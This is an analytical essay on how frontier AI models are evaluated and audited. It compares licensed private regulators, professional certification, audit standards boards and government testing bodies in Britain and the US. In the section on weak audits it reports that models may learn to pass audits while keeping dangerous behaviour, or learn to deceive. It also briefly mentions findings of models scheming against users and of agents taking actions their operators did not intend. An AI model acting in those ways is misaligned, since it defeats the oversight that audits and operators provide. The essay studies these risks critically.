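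Hadfield and Clark accept that the government would still need its own experts to judge the private regulators. They expect it to need fewer, because it might oversee five or ten regulators instead of a thousand AI companies. That reduction is plausible for hiring software or medical AI, but it mostly disappears for frontier models, because only a handful of companies build them and the government would have about as many regulators to oversee as developers.

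Private evaluators can also update their tests quickly. If the law fixes only the outcome, an evaluator that learns of a new kind of attack can add it to its tests the same week, without waiting for an agency to amend a rule. AI tests need frequent revision. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) quotes a practitioner who said that methods for evaluating AI agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. But an evaluator free to change its tests quickly can also make them easier, so its overseers have to keep up with the changes.

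Competition matters because nobody yet knows the best way to test these systems. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition. Three check whether the training data represents different groups, three run statistical tests on the system's results, and one asks jury-like panels to judge whether the system treats everyone fairly. Each country would license the regulators whose methods it trusts. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which draws on their work, also presents competition between private bodies as a way for society to discover how to govern with the help of advanced AI.

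Having several regulators may not lead to the discovery of many better methods if those they regulate cannot easily switch between them. In England and Wales, a 2007 law created a board to oversee several approved regulators of legal services. Nine were operating by the time Clark and Hadfield wrote, but a solicitor could hardly switch to the barristers' regulator without retraining as a barrister. The regulators therefore had little to gain from better methods, and most carried on much as before. AI developers could switch evaluators more easily, provided that a new evaluator did not need months to learn their systems.

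The fourth reason is reputation. A firm that tests models for many clients over many years puts its name on every report. It might lose one client by honestly reporting bad news, but it may lose all of them if a model it approved causes a disaster. A firm that expects to stay in business for decades should therefore prefer to be accurate. A long record also helps new clients recognise a good evaluator.

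But the argument holds only if the clients who pay for reports also punish inaccurate ones. Clark and Hadfield themselves note that after errors forced the rating agency Standard & Poor's to withdraw some ratings, it recovered from the damage to its reputation by issuing more optimistic ratings than its competitors. Companies that needed a rating to sell their bonds had little reason to object. An evaluator may likewise earn more from a reputation for leniency among the companies that hire it than from a reputation for accuracy among investors.

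### Making evaluation a profession

Some people who work in AI assurance want it to develop in a similar way to medicine and law, where governments license individual practitioners. Training, shared standards and credentials could help buyers tell a thorough test from a superficial one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, examined this approach in *Going pro?*, which draws on 15 semi-structured interviews held between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees included auditors, model evaluators, standards experts and people who train or certify others in the field.

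They agreed that evaluators need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience managing risk, and that a team is more likely than one person to have all three, but they disagreed about what the work consists of. Some with a background in finance wanted to reserve "audit" for a precisely defined procedure, while others used it as shorthand with clients. Groves and colleagues concluded that the field has to settle its scope, skills and core practices before it can become a profession.

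Nearly all the interviewees wanted common standards, but many thought the existing ones were poor because they cover whether a process exists but not how good it is. One auditor said a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard, with very little work or an enormous amount. Some interviewees thought even imperfect standards would get companies used to being assessed. Others feared such standards would turn assurance into symbolic compliance and discredit the profession.

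Most interviewees also favoured certifying evaluators, although they doubted it would solve everything. A client who can't judge an evaluator may not be able to judge their certificate either, and experienced practitioners may see no reason to get one. When asked who should issue certificates or set the standards, several suggested their own organisations.

The interviewees expected regulation and commercial demand to do much more than practitioners' ideals to drive the profession's growth. One wanted compulsory annual audits from 2027, to give the field a deadline. Most were wary of relying on regulation while governments were moving away from it. Two wanted regulators to have the power to act against certified evaluators who break professional norms, which would give a credential some of the force of Hadfield and Clark's licence.

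Interviews like these are good evidence of practitioners' opinions and complaints, but they can't show that certified evaluators find more dangers than uncertified ones. Many of the interviewees would also gain from a larger profession, though their sharp criticism of its best-known standard counts in the study's favour.

### Skills built by compliance work

A market that mainly sells proof of compliance might still train people who can later measure risk. Compliance work pays evaluators' salaries, gives them access to real systems and finances tools they can use for harder problems later. Groves and colleagues similarly advise evaluators to begin with what clients already care about, which is whether the product works, and to use the relationship to raise other risks over time. Their example is a model that reads medical scans but misses possible cancers in older women. A single test can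 reveal both the hospital's defective product and the safety problem.

Compliance markets can grow quickly. Since 2017 Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have run a joint programme in which a medical device maker can hire one private auditor to satisfy several countries' rules. According to Clark and Hadfield, the number of participating manufacturers rose from 222 in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018, with 14 auditing organisations serving them.

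However, those auditors check quality management, so the programme mainly shows that demand can produce many more people who do that. The argument is convincing for red teaming and technical evaluations, because a firm that spends five years attacking its clients' chatbots will end up with a library of attacks and staff who can invent new ones. It is much weaker for governance software and document reviews, because checking whether clients have a red-teaming policy mostly teaches staff to review policies.

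### What has to be true for the case to work

The government has to be able to observe the outcome it wants. It can count crashes per mile among the cars that each private regulator oversees, but for biological weapons it needs other evidence. Hadfield and Clark also propose that governments stress-test a regulator's procedures, for example by trying to break into systems it has approved. Government experts could similarly attack a frontier model that a private evaluator had passed and count a serious success against the evaluator. So the best case for private evaluation of the gravest risks depends on the government being able to do some testing itself.

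The threat to withdraw a licence must also be credible. American financial rules came to rely so heavily on the approved credit rating agencies that regulators could hardly threaten to remove one, even after the agencies gave top ratings to securities that collapsed in 2008. Officials also need enough staff to notice failures. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator had delegated much of its safety certification to manufacturers' own employees. Clark and Hadfield cite a government report of one inspector who was responsible for nearly 400 of these employees and reviewed the work of nine in a year. They blame weak oversight for both failures. They also note that Boeing's examiners worked for Boeing, whereas an independent evaluator would not work for the company it evaluates.

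The threat to revoke a licence is harder to carry out in frontier AI. If only two firms can test whether a model would help with biological weapons, revoking one firm's licence gives the other a monopoly. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers of a given kind of AI could not support a competitive market of regulators, though they hope a worldwide market would provide more clients.

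Finally, somebody with money or power has to value accuracy. In the compulsory scheme, the government does this through the licence. In a voluntary scheme, buyers have to value accuracy themselves or sell to customers, insurers or investors who value it. A buyer who only wants the certificate will look for the IVO most likely to grant it.

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, to study how to reward auditors for accuracy. In its model, companies race to develop a new AI capability, and one that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. When the prize is large and there are no effective auditors, companies as a group do better by being safe once the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/*s*, where *s* is how many times faster an unsafe company moves. But competition tends to make them safe only once the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3*s*). If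 skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33 and 78 percent. Between them, companies tend to skip safety work, which leaves them worse off as a group. A good auditor can change that by making unsafe behaviour less profitable.

The government in the model wants to subsidise good auditors but can't tell them from bad ones. Paying auditors for each violation they catch backfires, because companies see how good their auditor is and behave well under a good one. A good auditor then has nothing to catch and earns nothing, so auditors stop investing in better tools. Bova et al. recommend paying auditors by default and withholding the money when evidence shows that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Finding that evidence again requires a capable government. The benefit also shrank when the simulated market had about ten AI companies instead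 of 50, and frontier AI is closer to ten.

### Sponsors who stand to profit

The California Senate Judiciary Committee described Fathom as "an entity with hopes of becoming an MRO", one of the bodies that Fathom's own bill would authorise. Fathom estimated that only a handful of organisations had the necessary expertise and counted itself among them. A critic could conclude that the campaign for independent verification is meant to win customers.

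Supporters can reply that the scheme is meant to be profitable, because Hadfield and Clark want profit to draw money and engineers into safety testing. Somebody who believes in the idea may well want to do the work. Laws that keep unqualified people from practising medicine benefit both doctors and patients, so a sponsor's financial interest is a poor reason to reject licensing altogether.

A future licence holder gains from weak supervision and few competitors, which is a good reason to read the bill's details closely. The California bill told the attorney general to consider whether an applicant was independent of the AI industry but set no threshold. Each approved body would have audited its own independence and reported the result. Those provisions would have suited any applicant, whatever Fathom's motives. A legislature could bar a bill's sponsors from holding a licence for the first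 few years, although that might exclude some of the few organisations able to do the work.

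## The case that the market sells proof of compliance

A licence for evaluators protects the public only if officials can tell a thorough test from a shallow one. American judges once had a similar task when they had to decide whether employers' anti-discrimination policies worked, but they often skipped it. The sociologist Lauren Edelman built a theory on what followed. Applied to AI, her theory describes how a market could end up selling proof of compliance without anyone planning it.

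### How employers shaped discrimination law

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but did not tell employers how to prevent it. Edelman calls the result "legal endogeneity", because the organisations that the law governed came to shape its meaning. The process has four steps:

1. Employers respond to the vague law with visible structures, such as equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies.
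2. Personnel managers and lawyers spread these structures until most respectable employers have them.
3. Employers' lawyers present the structures in court as evidence of fair treatment.
4. Judges start to infer fair treatment from the structures without asking whether they work, which gives other employers a reason to adopt them.

Employers can take all four steps in good faith. A manager may set up a grievance procedure hoping it will help, and never learn that employees are afraid to use it. Researchers use the term "symbolic compliance" for structures that signal obedience to a rule without necessarily changing the conduct it targets.

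Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011) tested the theory in *When organizations rule*, using a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures, treating them as evidence of fairness without properly examining them. By 1999, judges did this in more than 35 percent of district court opinions.

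*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) used the same sample to study who won. Each structure that a judge deferred to without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds. Each structure that a judge examined and found adequate cut them by about 70 percent, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much as one found adequate.

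In a 2000 case, an employee said her supervisor had harassed her. The company's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the alleged harasser, and did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the company, saying that "any reasonable policy will do".

Judges may sometimes have decided for the employer first and cited the policy afterwards. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, but the pattern also held when they compared opinions by the same judge. It was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees and had less need for an excuse to rule against them.

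### From a pledge to a legal standard

*Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) identifies three conditions that encourage symbolic compliance: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law. Scholars of technology have mostly applied the theory to privacy, but an AI company's pledge to "conduct external red teaming" also meets all three. The pledge is vague, nobody can count the disasters that testing prevented, and many lawyers and consultants offer to explain what it requires.

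The company's lawyers first have to decide what counts as red teaming. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) notes that assessment methods range from broad exploratory attacks to narrow tests of a single metric, and that vague terms let companies pass off "checkbox compliance" as rigour. Suppose the lawyers choose something the company can easily prove it did, such as hiring an outside firm for two weeks and getting a signed report. Other companies' lawyers would copy it, because following competitors is easy to defend. Vendors would then sell the two-week test as a standard package, and an industry body would list it as good practice.

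Suppose a model then helps someone commit a serious crime, and the victims sue. The judge doesn't know how to assess a red-teaming method, so she asks whether the company did what careful developers do. It did, because the developers had set the standard themselves. If she accepts that answer, two weeks of testing becomes roughly what the law requires, and a testing firm that recommends six weeks will struggle to justify the extra four.

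The lawsuit is the speculative part, since the evidence that judges behave this way comes from employment law. New York City's 2021 law requiring bias audits of hiring software is a partial precedent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that the law gives auditors a reason to be only as independent as its text demands. CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) adds that the law's scope appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do. The example shows that audits can achieve little, but it doesn't show that the audited companies defined the law, because legislators wrote the narrow rule.

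### Why effort goes where it can be measured

Edelman's theory explains why authorities might accept a shallow test, and economics helps to explain why a buyer who sincerely wants a deep one might not get it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes say the teacher will drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

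In the simplest version of the model, a builder divides attention between *t*₁, the care taken over details that the homeowner can't measure, and *t*₂, finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure. The builder's pay is α*x* + β, where *x* measures punctuality, α is the bonus rate and β is a fixed fee. An hour of either task is equally tiring. If α is above zero, only time spent on punctuality raises the builder's pay, so *t*₁ falls to zero. The model assumes that a house built without any care is worthless, however punctual the builder. The best contract therefore sets α at zero and pays a flat fee, relying on the builder's willingness to do some work without a bonus.

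Competition can reward AI testing vendors for each check they complete if the vendor with the longest list of checks wins the next contract, even though customers rarely pay a bonus per check. Suppose a vendor has 100 hours to test a chatbot and spends 60 on 60 documented checks and 40 on an open-ended search for failures that nobody has thought of. If each hour of searching has a 2 percent chance of finding a serious flaw that the checks miss, the search has a 55 percent chance of finding at least one.

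A competitor offers 90 checks and 10 hours of searching. If each of the extra 30 checks has a 0.2 percent chance of catching such a flaw, the competitor's chance of finding one is only 23 percent. But its report lists 90 completed checks, compared with the first vendor's 60. The customer can't easily see the difference in searching, because 40 diligent hours that found nothing look the same in a report as 40 hours in which the testers did very little. The first vendor will have to add checks or lose customers.

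The AI audit tools that vendors and researchers produce roughly fit this argument. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) describes a database of such tools, in which the largest group, with 184 entries, covers standards, self-assessment, documentation and the tracking of regulations. But that group includes free checklists and statements of principle, and the number of tools is weak evidence of what customers buy.

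The same problem affects developers. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Strategic Evaluation*, argue that developers specialise in the tasks that evaluators cover and neglect others that matter to society. They propose choosing the tasks at random, so developers can't prepare for particular ones. This would make the checks harder to game, but it wouldn't show a customer how hard a vendor had searched.

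Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the unmeasurable tasks to another. A developer could buy its checks from the cheapest competent firm and pay a different firm a flat fee to search. In their model, rewarding one task can also increase effort on another if doing the first makes the second easier. Running some standard attacks should make the search easier, but with a fixed budget of 100 hours, additional checks eventually leave too little time for it.

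### Whether a weak audit is worse than none

A market for proof might do harm as well as waste money. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) argues that current approaches to auditing "can be actively harmful" and describes several ways this could happen.

- Passing an easy audit can make a developer complacent.
- If the developer repeatedly tests a system against the same simple audit during training, the system may learn to pass the audit while keeping the dangerous behaviour, or even learn to deceive.
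- Developers may use an audit to find individual failures, patch them and release the system, although the failures were a sign that the whole system was unsafe.
- Voluntary schemes can give the impression of responsibility and so help companies to avoid regulation.

Some evaluators share part of this concern. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* lists false confidence, safety-washing (making a product look safer than it is) and overfitting to audits among the limitations of auditing. Even a careful reader may be unable to spot a bad audit. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) shows that technical details missing from the reported numbers can produce an audit's conclusion.

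Manheim and colleagues argue from plausible mechanisms and don't compare audited systems with unaudited ones. A rough calculation shows when they would be right. Suppose ten models in a hundred have a dangerous flaw, and a weak audit finds two of the ten, which the developers fix. If customers use the models as much as they would have without the audit, harm falls by a fifth. But if certificates persuade customers to use the models over 25 percent more, and harm grows in proportion to use, the remaining eight flawed models will do more harm than the original ten would have. Such an increase is quite possible, since developers buy certificates to win customers. It is less likely after a confidential test whose results only the developer's engineers see.

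### Audit standards boards

Manheim and colleagues want an independent board to set and continually update standards for auditing AI. The board would prefer principles to fixed rules, because companies tend to go as close to a fixed limit as they can. Auditors would examine a company's management and safety culture as well as its models, and would report serious failures even if the company had since corrected them. Auditors could sign confidentiality agreements, but the agreements would be public, so readers would know what an auditor couldn't say.

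The proposal leaves the board's powers unclear. Manheim and colleagues say that audits should provide transparency without creating requirements, but they also say that standards bodies should define tests a model must pass before development or release can continue. They would let a coalition of companies, auditors and governments decide how to fund the board and whether it would accredit auditors.

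Other proposals give the board more power over auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, as its model. It suggests that an AI equivalent could discipline auditors and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues would let an oversight body revoke auditors' credentials and fine them. They also suggest that a second auditor with the same access could repeat an audit to check whether the first had missed anything. Repeating audits is probably the most useful of these powers, because it would show whether the vendor in the earlier example had used its 40 hours well.

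A board could also repeat the history Edelman describes. Manheim and colleagues want AI companies to take an active part in the board, partly because a safety culture needs the industry's support. Those companies would then help define what a good audit is. An open process that includes regulators and the public would make the companies' influence easier to see, but Manheim and colleagues concede that a board alone would not prevent industry capture.

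### What evaluators gain from evaluation rules

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, Leicht argues that ordinary product testing can survive on commercial demand, but testing frontier models for catastrophic risks depends on political support, through grants, government contracts or laws that use the results. The same funders often support both the evaluators and the policy groups that campaign for such laws. Those groups are then in effect asking the government to guarantee work for their sister organisations. Leicht gives the example of Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher who helped to draft SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, while involved with Gray Swan, a for-profit evaluation company. Hendrycks eventually resolved the conflict of interest, but Leicht thinks it had already reduced support for the bill.

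A stake in the outcome is a poor reason to dismiss the work, as with Fathom's campaign for IVOs. The incentive to produce striking results may distort the evidence more than that stake does. A finding that a model can scheme against its users attracts attention even if the model does so in only 1 percent of trials, so evaluators gain little from working out how often it would happen in practice. Developers may also welcome such findings, because even a frightening ability shows that their models are capable.

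The evaluators Leicht describes therefore have a reason to deliver bad news, unlike the vendors of easy approval in the rest of the critics' case. In practice, the two groups' work can look alike because developers don't have to act on either's results. Writing around the time of OpenAI's o1 model, Leicht observed that no jurisdiction required a model to achieve particular results before release, and that developers kept releasing models alongside worrying findings. Each such release makes it easier to ignore the next warning. Leicht would like evaluations to lead to a clear recommendation, such as "don't release this at all", and would separate testing from the campaign to require it.

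*Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, a post by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, goes further and argues that these evaluations do net harm. It says they make sense only if laws stop dangerous models from being released, and that they draw money and talent away from the effort to pass such laws. It also objects that evaluations leave outsiders to prove that a model is dangerous, when developers should have to prove that their research won't cause human extinction. The post recommends supporting ControlAI instead, so its author also has an interest in where the money goes.

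Commenters replied that several relevant laws do exist, including the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, and that evaluators helped get such laws passed. They also argued that legislators can more easily require a test if somebody already knows how to perform it. That is a good reason to have evaluators before a law exists, but Edelman's theory suggests that the law may then incorporate whatever test the evaluators already sell.

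### What paperwork can do

Documents can be used against the companies that commission them. In the employment cases, each structure that a judge examined and found inadequate made the employee far more likely to win. In 1986 a Mississippi power company claimed it had denied a woman a promotion under its policy against employing relatives. The court read the policy and found that the promotion would not have broken it, and that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, so the woman won. A red-teaming report that described a serious weakness could similarly be used against a developer that released the model anyway.

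Some authorities examine more than paperwork. According to the Compliance Podcast Network's *Trust Is Not a Control*, US Justice Department guidance has prosecutors consider whether a company's compliance programme is well designed, and having a policy on paper isn't enough. The prospect of such scrutiny could lead companies to act on unfavourable reports, but also to ask for vaguer ones. Written records are most useful for later enforcement if a rule specifies what they must contain, but *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most AI regulations and frameworks lack guidance on rigorous reporting.

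Routine checks also catch common failures. Many people who misuse a chatbot will try an attack they found online, and testing the chatbot against a standard list of known attacks can show whether it works. A vendor can cheaply repeat these tests after every update, which it can't do with an expert's six-week search. This is compatible with the critics' argument, which is about adding routine checks after many have already been done.

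Apollo Research argues that several overlapping audits are more likely to catch a risk before it does damage. This is the best reason to think a poor test is better than none, but it holds only if the tests differ, so a market that standardises audits loses much of the benefit of overlap. Two auditors who each catch half of all flaws will together catch three-quarters if their mistakes are unrelated, but only half if they use the same checklist.

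A more basic qualification, supported by evidence from Edelman's own field, is that companies' internal structures can work if somebody sets a measurable goal and holds the company to it. Krieger and colleagues cite research which found that diversity training and diversity evaluations did little for women and minorities, whereas hiring and promotion targets that the company was accountable for increased their numbers in management. *Political Economy and Working Law* (2019) also argues that managers' versions of compliance are not always harmful. Setting such goals and enforcing them is harder for AI risks than for hiring.

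### What would prove the critics wrong

Critics can make their theory impossible to refute by calling every document symbolic. Researchers can test the theory only if it predicts something about conduct that they can measure without relying on the documents.

Repeating audits would be a good first test of the claim that the market sells proof of compliance. Second teams would have the same access as the commercial auditors and more time for open-ended searching. If they rarely found serious flaws that the auditors had missed, the critics would be wrong. A high rate of missed flaws would support the critics, although the flaws may also have been hard to find in the time available.

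Buyers' choices could also provide evidence. A researcher could offer companies two testing packages that led to the same certificate, one of which cost more because it included 40 extra hours of searching for problems. Buyers who only wanted proof of compliance would choose the cheaper package. If many paid for the extra hours, and came back after those hours had uncovered problems, they would be paying to have problems found.

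If Edelman's theory applies to AI, judges and regulators will accept the existence of a red-teaming programme as evidence of care. That prediction would be wrong if courts repeatedly examined what the testers had tried and counted shallow testing against the developer.

The claim that weak audits do harm needs separate evidence, because an audit could be mostly for show and still do some good. Researchers could test whether such audits falsely reassure buyers by giving purchasing managers the same description of an AI product, showing half the managers a certificate from a superficial audit as well, and asking them all what they would let the product do. If the certificate didn't change the managers' answers, or changed them only as much as the audit justified, false reassurance would be a weak argument against imperfect audits.

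## The case for testing by public bodies

A second audit would show what the first one missed, but neither the developer nor the first auditor has much reason to pay for it. Some researchers want the state itself to test for the most serious risks, mainly because the people a disaster would harm take no part in the sale. If a model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, few of the victims will be the developer's customers.

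Suppose a thorough test costs $5 million and lowers the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The test saves $20 million on average, four times its cost. But if the developer could pay only $1 billion of the damage before going bankrupt, outsiders would bear the rest, which economists call an externality. The test would then save the developer only $1 million on average, so the developer would choose a cheaper one. Even an honest and skilled evaluator can't correct this, because nobody has ordered the thorough test.

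This argument shows that the government should make sure somebody runs the test, but not that civil servants should run it. A law could instead require developers to buy the test, as Hadfield and Clark propose, or the state could fund private evaluators.

### How other industries divide the work

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) looked for those reasons in nine existing auditing systems. Eight are American: aircraft certification, approval of medical software, authorisation of radio devices, audits of listed companies' accounts, risk monitoring of financial securities, and separate cybersecurity checks on nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

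The study divides an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and records who does each. Public bodies tended to do more of the work in industries where a few companies dominated the market and where "criticality" was high. Criticality has four parts:

- how uncertain the risks are
- how badly a failure could hurt outsiders
- how much it costs to verify a company's claims
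- how sensitive the information is that the auditor has to see

In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three steps. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials only check the auditors. A faulty radio does less damage than a faulty aircraft, and there are too many kinds of radio for officials to test them all.

Stein and colleagues recommend dividing AI audits in a similar way. Public bodies would take part directly in tests for critical risks when those tests require sensitive information or access to a model's inner workings. A private market under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and standard benchmarks, which need only the model's answers. One good reason for this division is that some of the information is sensitive. A detailed account of how to get a model to help with a weapon is itself dangerous,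 and governments already have security clearances for people who handle such material.

Public testers may also share more of what they learn. The study cites oil companies, which did not always share their research on climate change. In several of the nine industries, public bodies used their access to learn about the risks and write standard methods, and private auditors later took over some of the work. Public testing of AI could likewise end once the tests become routine.

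The study rated each industry's conditions from 1 (low) to 3 (high) and averaged the ratings. It also counted the public staff who work on audits and scaled those counts to the American AI industry, which it valued at $25 billion in 2024.

| Auditing system | Average rating | Public audit staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
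| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Fewer than 30 | 250–400 |
| Financial securities | 1.5 | 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Fewer than 30 | Fewer than 30 |

From these figures, Stein and colleagues estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU may need hundreds of public auditors for advanced AI. The scaling is crude because it multiplies the 40 nuclear specialists by at least 30 and assumes that the need for auditors grows with an industry's revenue, which they admit may be wrong. Their separate assumption that testing for a single threat could take up to a dozen people is easier to check. Covering five threats would then take up to 60 people per model, and up to 240 if four developers each had a model ready in the same month.

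The study's rating for advanced AI ranges from 1.7, close to financial securities, to 2.86, above nuclear cybersecurity. Someone who thinks AI's risks are modest could therefore use the same method to argue for a mostly private system. The study also describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure whether the audits work. American aviation scores high for public involvement, yet its certification system failed before the two 737 MAX crashes.

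A public body can also run tests that somebody else wrote. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists four ways to develop a test: the government does it, works with a contractor, gives a grant to a third party, or leaves it to the AI companies. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the US government's testing centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

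### What the British institute does

The UK set up its AI Security Institute in November 2023. The institute tests frontier models before release and has found dozens of vulnerabilities that way, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). Non-profit groups in several countries use its testing software, and ten other countries have set up similar bodies.

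The institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it can test unreleased models only with the developer's consent. It may need the American government's consent as well. In October 2026 the White House reversed a decision to block British officials from testing advanced American models, according to press reports cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026).

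A recent comparison by the AI Security Institute shows what a funded public tester can add. The Institute compared the hacking abilities of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models, which developers run on their own systems. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

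A developer can't monitor or cut off people who run a downloaded model on their own computers. Banks and hospitals can therefore use the gap between closed and open models to estimate how long they have to prepare after a closed model gains a dangerous ability. No single developer had much reason to buy this comparison, because it covers competitors' models and mostly benefits other people. A well-funded university could have made it, so the result is a stronger argument for public funding than for government laboratories. The institute didn't need anyone's permission to test the open models.

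### What the American centre does

The institute's American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also obtains models by agreement. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI that provide for testing before release, and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

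The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (Associated Press, ABC News, 2026). If each employee cost $250,000, the centre's budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computing, and the British institute's would pay for about 320. So only the British institute could afford a staff of the size Stein and colleagues have in mind.

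Governments' trouble matching private pay is also the usual objection to public testing. The British institute pays less than private employers, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it has attracted top technical staff. Some specialists evidently accept lower pay in return for early access to every major developer's models and a chance to influence policy. A government that offers low pay without that access or influence will probably find it harder to recruit.

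Skilled public testers can still have accidents. In a September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) listed the institute, OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations that had reported AI agents taking consequential actions their operators did not intend.

### The unpublished testing framework

In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to write a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft, and on 4 August officials went through the finished document with a group of companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that officials did not plan to publish it. According to The Next Web, the threshold for which models the framework covers and the tests of hacking ability are both classified.

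Critics objected to the framework's secrecy. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported worries that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer without knowing what they would be agreeing to. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the document published. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) argued that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the document. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, said that a "black box" testing system violates the rule of law.

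Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. The group argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products without legislation authorizing it to do so. The government reached an agreement with the group in September but later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

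In a letter of 30 October, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). One was the seven-page framework itself. Another 28 were messages telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and also cited commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. In August, however, an official had told reporters the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified some of it since, but outsiders can't tell.

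Some of this secrecy is reasonable, because leaked questions would spoil the tests and a detailed report of a successful attack could help criminals. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish which dangers it tests for, how long the tests last, who judges the results and what happens when a model does badly. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell a thorough government test from a superficial one, which is the same problem buyers have with private vendors.

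American car safety shows that a government can test a product in public. Officials crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set national standards. The AI centre used to publish reports too, but according to Gizmodo, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had told it to stop by June 2026.

### Political pressure and national industry

A public tester may need to please ministers, though not clients. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the American centre to report to it informally. Critics feared that political staff would alter or mute its findings, while others hoped the connection would bring it more money and prominence. The centre's leadership was already unstable. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months.

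Governments also have other dealings with the companies they test. Earlier in 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". If the same administration tested Anthropic's next model and reported a serious danger, the company and its customers could reasonably wonder whether the dispute had influenced the result.

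A government that wants its own companies to win has a reason to publicise the flaws of foreign models and keep quiet about those of domestic ones. When the Associated Press asked about the centre, the White House didn't answer specific questions but promised "continued U.S. leadership". Britain has less national pride at stake in American models, but its institute can test them before release only while their developers remain willing, so it has some of the same reasons as a hired auditor to avoid offending them, even though they don't pay it.

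A guaranteed budget, a fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would all reduce the political pressure on a public testing agency. Using both public and private testers would also help. They have different reasons to stay silent, since a private firm fears losing a client and an agency fears angering a minister, so it is less likely that both would stay silent about the same danger.

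### Self-policing and goodwill

Shortly before the companies signed the Accord, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that the White House prefers to let the industry police itself. An official argued that the companies have the most expertise and should agree among themselves on what they want. "These people are not 12-year-olds," the official said, adding that companies worried about their models had "every right, reason and ability to throttle" them.

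The official is right that developers know their models best and can act fastest. But a developer that slows down alone bears the whole cost in lost sales, while much of the benefit goes to outsiders, so it doesn't have enough reason to slow down even though it can. Some White House officials also consider the existing private evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, which would normally be an argument for a stronger public tester.

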